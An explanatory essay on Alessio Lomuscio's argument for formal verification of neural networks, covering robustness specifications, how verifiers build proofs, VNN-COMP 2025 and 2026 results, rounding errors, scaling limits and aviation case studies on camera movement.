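# Alessio Lomuscio's case for formal verification in AI safety and its limits

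## What Lomuscio argues in public

Alessio Lomuscio is Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London, where he leads the Safe AI Lab, and the founder of Safe Intelligence, a company that sells tools for checking machine-learning models. He first worked on the logic of multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act and reason about one another. He turned to neural networks in about 2015 and to vision-language models and AI agents in 2025, according to the timeline on his homepage. For most of his career he has worked on formal verification, proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification for every input in a defined set. He argues that engineers need such proofs because testing leaves too much of a neural network's behaviour unexamined.

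Lomuscio makes most of his public case in short talk abstracts and a few university articles. The abstracts use some terms without defining them, but a single example can show what they mean.

### Testing and proving

An image classifier might label a photograph of a traffic light as red, amber or green. A set of 2025 workshop slides from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, gives the usual mathematical description of such a classifier as a function f: ℝⁿ → {c₁, …, cₖ}, which takes n numbers and returns one of k labels. If the photograph measures 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, then n is 30,000 and k is 3.

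To test the network, engineers collect labelled photographs, run the network on each and count the mistakes. If it gets 9,990 out of 10,000 right, they can expect about 99.9% accuracy on new photographs that resemble the collection, but they can't be certain that it will label any particular new photograph correctly.

A proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of the property to be proved, including the inputs for which it must hold. The commonest one concerns robustness, the property that the output stays the same, or within set limits, under a given range of perturbations. A perturbation is a bounded change to an input, such as added noise, different lighting or a shifted camera. For a photograph x₀ of a red light, a simple robustness specification reads:

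f(x) = red for every x such that |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i from 1 to n.

If colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, each of the 30,000 numbers can take five values, which makes 5³⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures that a driver could not tell apart. That number has about 21,000 digits, so nobody can test every picture. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a specification or find an input that violates it, analyses the whole set at once. If it proves the specification, the photograph is certified for that range of noise. If it finds a picture in the set that the network labels green, the engineers can study that failure.

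Lighting changes can be specified in a similar way, as x = a·x₀ + b, where a changes the contrast, b changes the brightness, and both vary continuously between limits. The specification then covers infinitely many versions of the photograph. Other changes, such as a turned lamp housing or a different street behind it, have no such simple formula. For these, Lomuscio proposes specifications in the latent space, the space of compressed codes from which a generative model produces images. If g is the generator and z₀ is the code of the photograph, the specification can require f(g(z)) = red for every z near z₀. The proof then covers the images that g generates, and someone still has to show that they resemble real streets.

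A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. A program that always answered "don't know" would be sound but useless. An unsound verifier is worse, because it may certify the photograph even though the set contains a picture labelled green.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the traffic-light reader, it might include daylight and dusk, light rain, and distances from 10 to 80 metres. Certifying a photograph covers only one point in that domain and a small region around it. A network can also be robust but wrong, since one that labels every picture green is perfectly robust. The specification therefore has to include the correct label, which a person has to supply.

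### The statements, from about 2013 to 2025

Lomuscio was concerned with trust before he worked on neural networks. In his inaugural lecture at Imperial, around 2013, he asked whether people should trust self-driving cars and robot babysitters "to do no harm". He looked for the answer in model checking, which explores the states a system can reach and checks them against a logical formula. The lecture's abstract is in Imperial College London's *Can autonomous machines be trusted?*. According to the biography published with it, he had applied model checking to autonomous underwater vehicles, web services and security protocols. Programmers write the rules of such systems, whereas a trained neural network has only numerical weights, which are set by training.

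In 2018, the Royal Academy of Engineering gave Lomuscio a Chair in Emerging Technologies, worth £1.3 million over ten years, to develop verification for systems built from machine learning. *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies*, a press release from Imperial College London, quotes him calling the problem "the question of the decade and next" in computer science. He plans to start with guarantees for simple networks and move on to large and recurrent ones, and he adds that the methods still need developing and evaluating.

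The call for government action comes from the press office, not Lomuscio. The press office wrote that "a regulatory policy is required to certify autonomous systems", and Nick Jennings, the university's vice-provost for research, added that the programme would form the basis for certification efforts at government level. The press office also wrote that verification is vital for safe deployment and that many current and future systems "will be entirely impossible to verify". Together, these two claims would keep many systems off the market, but the article does not discuss this.

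His laboratory, the Safe AI Lab, described the aim more boldly in *Alessio Lomuscio awarded RAEng fellowship* (2018), saying the research would guarantee that robotic and autonomous systems based on machine learning "are correct". He has promised less in his later abstracts.

Certification does appear in one abstract for a talk of his own, at a data-science conference in the summer of 2021. Tommy Flowers Network's *Towards verifying neural systems* describes the obstacle to deploying AI as its "inherent fragility and difficulty of certification and explainability". Certification here means official approval, which is much broader than certifying one photograph, and the abstract presents it as a difficulty without calling for a law. The abstract also describes the formal verification of AI systems as "largely unexplored", which seems a little strong for 2021, because the CWI slides describe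 much progress since 2017 and list five methods for neural networks.

Later that summer he gave an interview to the podcast DataCafé. The show notes for the episode, *Deep Learning Neural Networks*, extend the case from danger to fairness, but they are in the hosts' words and so are weaker evidence of his views. The hosts write that a verifier can prove whether a particular defined bias exists in a network that decides on loans. For example, one could require that changing only the applicant's gender never changes the decision. In 2022 he combined his older and newer work in a Berlin keynote on agents that have both neural and symbolic parts (Safe AI Lab, *Alessio Lomuscio gives keynote on Neural-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, 2022).

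Lomuscio sets out the current form of his argument in the nearly identical abstracts of three talks. He gave the first on 14 May 2024 at the London premises of the defence technology company QinetiQ, according to IEEE (2024), the engineers' professional body. The second was on 17 February 2025 at I-X, Imperial's AI initiative, and the third was an online seminar on 21 March 2025, which AISB (2025), a British learned society for AI, announced jointly with its Italian counterpart. In all three abstracts he writes that testing is "inherently limited in coverage" and expensive in several domains, and that verification gives guarantees around selected inputs and can also improve training. He illustrates the method with aviation work with Boeing.

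The versions differ only in their endings. At I-X he ends with the methods and examples. In IEEE AESS's *Towards the assurance of AI-based systems via formal verification* he says he will argue that the resulting models are "more robust and better understood", which would allow them to be deployed in industry. For the AISB seminar the goal is "society critical" applications.

Lomuscio also has money at stake. He launched Safe Intelligence in 2021 and is its chief technology officer. Steven Willmott is chief executive, though the AISB notice still gives Lomuscio that title. On 20 February 2025, three days after the I-X talk, UKTN's *Imperial spinout building AI model testing system raises £4m* (2025) reported a seed round of £4.15 million. The lead investor, Amadeus Capital Partners, describes command-line tools and a platform for verification and "robustification", which means automatically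 strengthening models. The products handle images and tabular data, and some of the techniques are meant to extend to language models later.

The intended customers work where errors are very expensive or endanger people. In *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, an article for Imperial's news pages, Silverman mentions lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft. He illustrates the method with an autopilot landing at sunset. A test tries the light of one sunset, while the platform checks the full range of lighting changes a sunset could create. He also writes that the software is designed to ensure critical systems "perform as intended", a much stronger claim than any in Lomuscio's abstracts. A separate technology offer on the EU-Japan Centre's site, with Lomuscio as inventor, advertises "verification leading to certification" of autonomous systems but states that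 the toolkit needs tailoring to each application.

The argument's conclusion, that verification makes valuable uses of AI possible, is also the company's sales pitch. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but independent evidence for it deserves extra weight.

Lomuscio has said little in public about policy, including what a regulator should demand and who should do the checking. His World Economic Forum profile describes his ambition as validating intelligent systems before deployment and mentions an interest in how AI will affect society and labour. There seems to be no record of him giving a Forum session or evidence to a parliamentary committee.

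### The argument as five premises

The steps of Lomuscio's argument are listed in order below. He does not number them himself, and the second is implicit in what he writes about coverage.

1. Tests sample finitely many inputs.
2. Failures can lie between the inputs that testers tried.
3. Verification covers infinitely many inputs near a chosen one.
4. Training guided by verification produces more robust models.
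5. More robust models open up safety-critical uses.

Tests are finite, but this matters only if they give too little confidence for the job at hand. Suppose testers draw 3,000 photographs at random from the operational design domain and the network makes no mistakes. They can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in a thousand, which is plenty for sorting holiday pictures. An engineer who needs a rate below one in a billion would have to test about three billion photographs without a mistake, and would also have to be sure that they resemble what the camera will meet on the road. The objection about coverage is therefore strongest where tolerable failure rates are very low or the test collection doesn't represent real conditions well. The abstracts don't include this arithmetic, nor do they make the stronger claim that testing can never justify deployment.

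There is good evidence that networks can fail on inputs very close to ones they handle correctly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, 2025) summarises a famous paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which found that even the most accurate networks fail to be robust. Szegedy's main example used pixel changes too small to see. The argument also requires that such failures occur in use, which they will if an attacker can alter the picture. If the only disturbances are sun, rain and a dirty lens, a failure that depends on 30,000 precisely chosen colour values may never occur, and it is better to specify changes in lighting or camera angle. Silverman adds that more sophisticated models are more fragile, but he cites no source for this, and the argument doesn't need it.

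The argument depends most on the third premise, which Lomuscio words carefully. He promises guarantees that a model meets its specifications in a "dense neighbourhood of selected inputs", meaning that the proof leaves no gaps inside the region around each input, and that somebody chose those inputs. For the premise to hold, the verifier must be sound and finish in reasonable time on a network of useful size, and the specification must describe changes that matter.

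Even then, the guarantee is much weaker than a proof that the system is safe. Suppose engineers have certified 1,000 photographs of traffic lights with ε set to 2, and tomorrow the car photographs another light from a metre closer. Every edge in the picture has moved, and many colour values differ by far more than 2 from those in any certified photograph, so the new picture almost certainly lies outside all 1,000 certified regions, where no theorem applies. If engineers choose 1,000 photographs at random and 950 pass verification, they can reasonably expect around 95% of new photographs to be robust as well. Verification tells them far more about each sampled photograph than testing does, but the 95% is still a statistical estimate that depends, as in testing, on the sample being representative.

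Lomuscio claims that models trained with verification can be inherently more robust than standard ones. Such training usually penalises a network for the worst answer it could give anywhere in the region around each training picture, instead of only for its answer on the picture itself. Supporting the claim requires testing both kinds of model on the same perturbations. It also requires checking that the verification-trained network still classifies ordinary photographs accurately, because the easiest way for a network to be robust is to give every picture the same answer.

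The last step moves from mathematics to engineering and regulation. It holds only if fragility is what keeps AI out of these uses, regulators will accept proofs of robustness as evidence, and the properties proved are the ones whose failure hurts people. Manjari Chandran-Ramesh of Amadeus says in Silverman's article that banks and insurers hold back because they fear their models are not robust enough. She may well be right, though she has a financial interest in the remedy.

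Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in dependable systems, explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would rather trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems that engineers can fully analyse. In the car, that might be a separate brake that responds to crossing traffic however the network classifies the light. A thousand certified neighbourhoods fall far short of near-complete understanding, so on this view they could strengthen the case for a guarded network but would not justify removing the guard. Lomuscio's wording is compatible with this. His claim is for models "inherently more robust than present learning and testing approaches" can deliver, which is a comparison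 with current practice and sets no threshold for safety.

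## Evidence from benchmarks: how large a network can be verified

Lomuscio's third premise holds only if a verifier can finish in reasonable time on a network of useful size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verifier proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. But the same verifier left more than a third of the tasks unsettled on two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, and the reasons have to do with how verifiers construct a proof.

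### How a verifier makes a proof

Many networks consist of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Weighted sums are easy to analyse exactly, but ReLU makes the analysis hard because it follows a different rule on each side of zero.

In 2017, Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti showed how to write ReLU units as linear constraints. Suppose z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. In the usual form of the encoding, the output h and a binary variable δ, which can only be 0 or 1, satisfy:

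h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·δ, h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

These constraints force h = z when δ is 1 and h = 0 when δ is 0. The verifier encodes the whole network as a list of such constraints, then adds the constraint that the property fails. A standard optimisation program searches for values that satisfy them all. Any values it finds give a counterexample, and if it shows that there are none, the property holds for every input in the set.

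The encoding needs limits l and u for each unit. Verifiers obtain them by bound propagation, which carries ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer. Here is a very small network, with inputs x₁ and x₂ that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂

The aim is to prove that y is always positive. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting the largest possible value of each gives y ≥ −0.1, which neither proves nor disproves that y is always positive. The bound is correct but loose, because h₁ can reach 0.2 only when x₁ is the larger input and h₂ only when x₂ is, so they can't both reach it at once.

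Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding y in each one. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2, so y ≥ 0.1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so again y ≥ 0.1. The two cases cover every input, so y is always positive.

The best current tools get tighter bounds than plain ranges by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, which keeps track of how its output depends on the inputs. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.5z + 0.1. Applying this to both units gives h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1. The x terms cancel in the sum, which leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2 and proves y ≥ 0.1 without any split. But when x₁ = x₂, the lines still allow h₁ to be as high as 0.1, although its true value is 0. In a deep network this error accumulates from layer to layer, so the verifier usually still has to split.

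A unit is undecided if its z could be positive or negative. Splitting an undecided unit doubles the number of possible cases, so n undecided units can need up to 2ⁿ branches. That is 1,024 branches for ten units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. In practice, a verifier drops a branch as soon as the bounds prove the property there, so it may visit only a tiny fraction of the possible branches.

VENUS, a tool that Elena Botoeva and others in Lomuscio's group published in 2020, also uses dependencies between units. In the small network, a positive x₁ − x₂ switches the first unit on and the second off, so VENUS doesn't need to examine the case where both are on. The group has also used mixed-integer constraints to check whole systems that contain neural networks, according to its overview *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2023).

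No such trick is likely to work on every network. For the competition, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester encoded 3-SAT problems, a type of logic puzzle, as ReLU networks. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also solve all 3-SAT problems quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Each task has a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a tool that answers "don't know" or runs out of time scores nothing. The rules cap the total time for each set of tasks at six hours, so most tasks have a limit of between 20 seconds and a few minutes.

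Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, came first, followed by NeuralSAT from George Mason University and the French tool PyRAT.

In 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track grew to 3,373 tasks on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It settled 92% of the tasks, and PyRAT settled 79%. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both combine bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics chips. Safe Intelligence helped pay for the computing but has no tool in the rankings. VENUS doesn't appear in either year, though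 Botoeva, now at the University of Kent, co-developed a newer tool called Bright, which came seventh in 2026.

The 94% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Nearly a third of the tasks involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and without those tasks α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching, settled 46%. On the other hand, the proposers of several task sets removed the easiest tasks in advance. Results for individual sets are more informative, so the table gives α,β-CROWN's results for seven of them.

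| Task set | Parameters per network | Time per task | Proved | Counterexample found | Settled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% |
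| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The result for VGG-16 is impressive, but it covers only 18 tasks, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. When the allowed change is small enough, most units stay either on or off, even in a large network, so the verifier has few units to split into separate cases. Raising ε, the size of the allowed change, can make the same network much harder to verify.

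Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify for another reason. They contain operations more complicated than ReLU, and a verifier has to enclose these between lines as well. The two transformers in the table are small, with two and three layers, and label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks. That result needs some caution. The people who proposed the tasks had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

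The traffic-sign benchmark most resembles the traffic-light reader in the previous section. No tool proved any of its 45 tasks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them and left nine unresolved, so verification only found faults on this benchmark.

Most of the competition's tasks concern robustness to noise, but some cover other properties. The collision-avoidance tasks check which turn a network advises for given ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. Other tasks check whether a predicted power-grid setting stays within physical limits or whether a controller keeps a drone stable. One set involves moving a camera by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

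None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a generative language model, though the sentence classifiers come closest. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier analyses only the small network that sorts these lists into two classes. The verifier has to prove that all points in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases get the same label. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 61% of these specifications, even though the proposers had trained the classifiers to resist such changes. These counterexamples are points in the box and need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Research on larger language models has begun, and one of the NeuralSAT team's recent papers is on an "abstract domain" for verifying GPT models.

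One set of results bears directly on Lomuscio's claim about training. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method that Lomuscio had helped develop, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. For ε = 2 on the 0–255 colour scale, one classifier labelled 83.5% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 66% were both correct and certified. For ε = 8, the same design scored about 57% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers get well over 95% of these pictures right, so a provable guarantee currently requires giving up a lot of accuracy. A wider version of the ε = 2 network had 60% certified, but the verifier ran out of time on another 14%, so up to about three-quarters could be robust.

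### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Verifiers also make mistakes. The 2026 organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for 1,135 answers in total. Agate, an unfinished tool, accounted for 955, and its developer blames a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. The count includes cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. These are less dangerous than false proofs because engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

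A false proof is harder to detect. For most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers learn that a proof is wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A clean record, such as those of Vibecheck and PyRAT, is therefore encouraging but does not show that a tool is sound. To make errors easier to catch, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a task set with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on that set. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each verifier to output a proof that can be checked separately.

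Even a verifier without bugs may reason about the wrong arithmetic. Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. With real numbers, both orders give 1. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes this one of his objections to proofs about neural networks, and calls proofs that ignore it "completely irrelevant". He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, and likes formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it.

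The objection seems too strong. In the small network above, y is at least 0.1, and rounding would change it by less than a millionth, so the conclusion still holds. The objection does apply when the proof's margin is about as small as the rounding error. In a large network, rounding errors pass through millions of operations, and someone has to show that they stay smaller than the margin.

The competition has had this problem. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits very slightly, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could score. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output themselves with one fixed version of the software. They still give points if the output misses the required limit by up to 0.0001, but they no longer count such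 a case against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

A more thorough reply is to include the arithmetic in the proof. PyRAT's developers say its bounds allow for floating-point rounding, but they guarantee this only on CPUs, and they use GPUs for large networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) makes the program that runs the network the target of verification.

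In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, the rounding of weights when engineers compress a network. They certify a picture's classification for every set of weights within the rounding range. They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, varying the weights of one layer by 0.2%, which corresponds to storing them in 8 bits. They certified 69 of 100 pictures, compared with 13 using an earlier method. Their tool does not yet model the fixed-point arithmetic that compressed networks often use.

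### How far the methods scale

Hatfield-Dodds's other technical objection is that networks have too many weights to reason about. He says even a "very small" model with a few billion parameters is far larger than verifiers can usefully handle. The competition results support him on language models. A model with three billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of VGG-16, and it is a transformer, which verifiers handle poorly even at small sizes.

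Many safety-critical components are much smaller than this. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, individual tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 tasks within 116 seconds each. The aircraft equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace contributed networks with up to 262,000 parameters that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and seven tools settled all 62 of those tasks. Engineers can therefore verify a small component and leave the rest of the system to other methods, but the proof covers only that component. Networks that interpret camera images are usually larger.

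Another way to handle larger networks is to accept weaker results. A sound but incomplete verifier can skip the branching, but it returns "unknown" more often. For networks that exact analysis cannot handle, Tumlin and colleagues run the network on sampled inputs and derive a statistical guarantee about the rest. The time this takes depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, but the result is closer to very careful testing than to a proof.

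Lomuscio's group has reached the largest sizes with a method called H²V. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) applies it to geometric changes. Rotating, scaling and horizontally shifting a picture can be described by three numbers, however many pixels the picture has. H²V runs a single curve through the space of these numbers, so that each position s on the curve stands for a combination of all three. It then searches for the position where f(s), the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, is smallest.

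To rule out a failure between sampled positions, the method relies on a limit to how fast f can change:

|f(s) − f(t)| ≤ H·|s − t|^(1/3).

Suppose the lead is 0.5 at two neighbouring samples that are 0.002 apart. Every position between them is within 0.001 of a sample, and the cube root of 0.001 is 0.1, so the lead can fall by at most 0.1 times H. If H is 1, the lead stays at or above 0.4 everywhere between them. If H is really 6, the lead could fall to −0.1, where the network would give the wrong label.

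The bound is therefore valid only if H is large enough, and H²V has to estimate H as it runs. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which the method is provably sound. Outside these conditions, it can in theory miss the true minimum and wrongly declare a network robust, and they rely on heuristics to make this unlikely. They found no wrong results on a large set of tasks from VNN-COMP and from a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. This is good evidence, but it comes from testing the verifier rather than from a proof. They call the method "validation", which seems the right word when the conditions don't hold.

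They report results on ImageNet for vision transformers and for standard image classifiers up to ResNet-152, which has about 60 million parameters. They also report results for networks that classify video. The figure of 300 million parameters comes from Safe Intelligence's own account of its 2025 research, which the conference organiser AI Engineer repeated in a company profile. It presumably refers to one of the transformers.

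The group's provably sound work on geometric changes has used much smaller pictures. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compute guaranteed limits for every pixel as a picture turns or shifts. Their method settled up to 32% more cases than earlier approaches, but they tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose pictures are at most 32 pixels wide. The group's *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends this approach to camera motion.

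Frontier language models are far larger than any of these networks. The leading American laboratories don't publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 3,000 times the largest figure for H²V. H²V's main shortcut would also be hard to apply to language models, because three numbers can't describe all the ways someone might rephrase a request.

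Safe Intelligence takes a different approach to such systems with Spec27, a product for AI applications and agents that it introduced in 2026. According to AI Engineer, customers define the behaviour they expect, and Spec27 generates tests and monitors the system without access to the model's weights.

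## Evidence from aviation: what a robustness proof says about real harm

Lomuscio takes his practical examples from aviation. In the abstract for his IEEE AESS talk, he lists three use cases developed with colleagues at Boeing: estimating an aircraft's distance from the centreline, detecting objects and detecting runways. The abstract gives no results, but some work with Boeing has been published. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-Based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), by Lomuscio, Panagiotis Kouvaros and others, applies the verifier VENUS to two of the company's systems, looking for conditions under which they can operate safely and for counterexamples where they fail to.

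A newer aviation study, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (May 2026), shows more clearly what such proofs cover. Jean-Guillaume Durand and Maxime Gariel of Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, wrote it with Kouvaros and Lomuscio of Safe Intelligence. They wanted to prove that a network's answer stays the same when the camera moves, as it does on every flight.

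The specification for pixel noise, which lets each pixel change by at most ε, handles camera movement badly. When a camera turns slightly, a pixel at the edge of a white runway marking can change from nearly black to nearly white. To allow that change, ε would have to be almost as large as the whole range of colour values. The specification would then cover nearly every possible picture, and no useful network gives them all the same label.

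### From camera movement to a proof

The method starts by turning the camera's movement into a formula for each pixel. If the scene is flat, a geometric rule called a homography matches each pixel of the new picture to the point it shows in the original. If a camera with a focal length of f pixels turns sideways (yaws) by an angle ψ, the centre of the new picture shows what was f·tan ψ pixels from the centre of the original. With f = 1,000 and a turn of 1°, that distance is about 17 pixels.

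That point usually falls between pixels, so the method takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. This gives a function G(ψ), the pixel's value as the camera turns. For one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign, G goes from black to white to grey within 10°.

Verifiers can't easily handle such a curve, so the method encloses it between straight lines. It samples G at several angles and fits one line just below all the samples and another just above them. The curve may still cross a line between samples, so the bounds are not yet sound.

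A Lipschitz constant L fixes this by limiting how fast the gap between line and curve can change as the camera turns. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, L is 2 per degree, and the lower line is 0.02 below the curve at two samples 0.1° apart. Every angle between them is within 0.05° of a sample, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.1. The curve can therefore dip at most 0.08 below the line, and lowering the line by that much makes it a sound lower bound. If a third sample halfway between also has a gap of 0.02, lowering the line by 0.03 is enough. The program keeps splitting the range until any improvement from more samples would be smaller than a chosen tolerance.

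The H²V method also relies on a limit of this kind, but it applies the limit to the network's output and has to estimate it. Durand and colleagues apply theirs to pixel values and derive it from the geometry, so their bounds are provably sound. Their formula for yaw breaks down at certain angles, but all of these are 72° or more, far outside the range they tested.

In the last step, an adapted version of the verifier VENUS takes the lines for all the pixels and searches between them for a picture that changes the network's answer. If there is none, the answer is the same for every camera position in the range.

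Much of the procedure comes from Batten and colleagues, who fitted and shifted lines in the same way for pictures that are rotated, moved, stretched or sheared. They also used several line segments for each pixel, which follow a curve more closely than a single line does. The 2026 study adds changes of perspective and a faster program. For rotations of up to 5°, which both methods can handle, the average time for a CIFAR-10 picture fell from 910 seconds to 99 on a laptop. For rotations of up to 20°, it fell only from 891 seconds to 531, with bounds about 7% tighter.

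The proofs assume an ideal camera with known lens distortion, a flat scene, and no objects that block the view as the camera moves. The flat scene is needed only when the camera changes position, not when it purely rotates. Hangars and trees violate that assumption, though a runway nearly meets it. The method also has to fill in whatever comes into view at the edge of the picture, and the standard choice is black. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, 34% of pictures passed with black edges and 42% with mirrored ones, so the result depends partly on filler that a real camera would never record.

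### Results and what "not certified" means

Durand and colleagues tested networks from VNN-COMP on 100 pictures from each of three collections. The table gives the share that the verifier certified.

| Camera movement | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
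| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertically, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The networks did best on roll and sideways movement, which under the paper's assumptions only rotate or shear the picture. Training often includes such distortions. The results also depended heavily on the range of movement. For yaw on MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°.

The next test used a network that predicts whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or go around. Its developers had trained it on pictures of landing approaches without trying to make it robust. The verifier certified 16% of test pictures for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

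The two tests shift the image by very different amounts. For a level camera 100 metres above the runway with f = 1,000, moving 10 cm sideways shifts a point that is 200 pixels below the image centre by only a fifth of a pixel, while a 1° turn shifts the centre by about 17 pixels. The 16% therefore seems more worrying than the 1%.

But failing to certify a picture doesn't show that the network fails when the camera moves. The network may have been wrong about the original picture, since a case counted as robust only if the answer was correct and stayed unchanged. The verifier may have run out of time. It may also have found an error on a picture that lies between the lines but that no camera position could produce. The lines leave more room for such pictures as the range of movement grows, which may explain part of the fall from 76% to zero on MNIST. To show a real failure, engineers have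 to pick a camera position, compute the picture it would give and run the network on it.

The traffic-sign tests had 178 timeouts, about 30% of the cases if all 100 pictures were tested with all six movements. Even so, these networks are probably fragile, since pixel noise alone produced counterexamples in most of the traffic-sign tasks at VNN-COMP 2026. The evidence is weaker for the runway classifier, and certification rates can't show how often it would fail in flight. The paper's statement that networks can be "highly vulnerable" to camera movement may well be true, but it needs counterexamples to support it.

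### From the specification to a crash

Even if better training fixed all of this and a verifier certified every test picture, the proof of robustness would still not show that landings are safe.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report by GE researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows how much separates a robustness proof from a conclusion about real harm. The researchers analyse a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, much as in Boeing's centreline use case. Lomuscio had no part in the report, and it isn't FAA policy.

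An estimate, like a label, can be robust but wrong. A verifier might prove that camera shake never changes a network's estimate by more than 10 cm, even if the network estimates that the aircraft is two metres from the centreline when it is actually five. Durand and colleagues avoid this problem for test pictures by counting only correct answers, but nobody labels the pictures taken during a landing.

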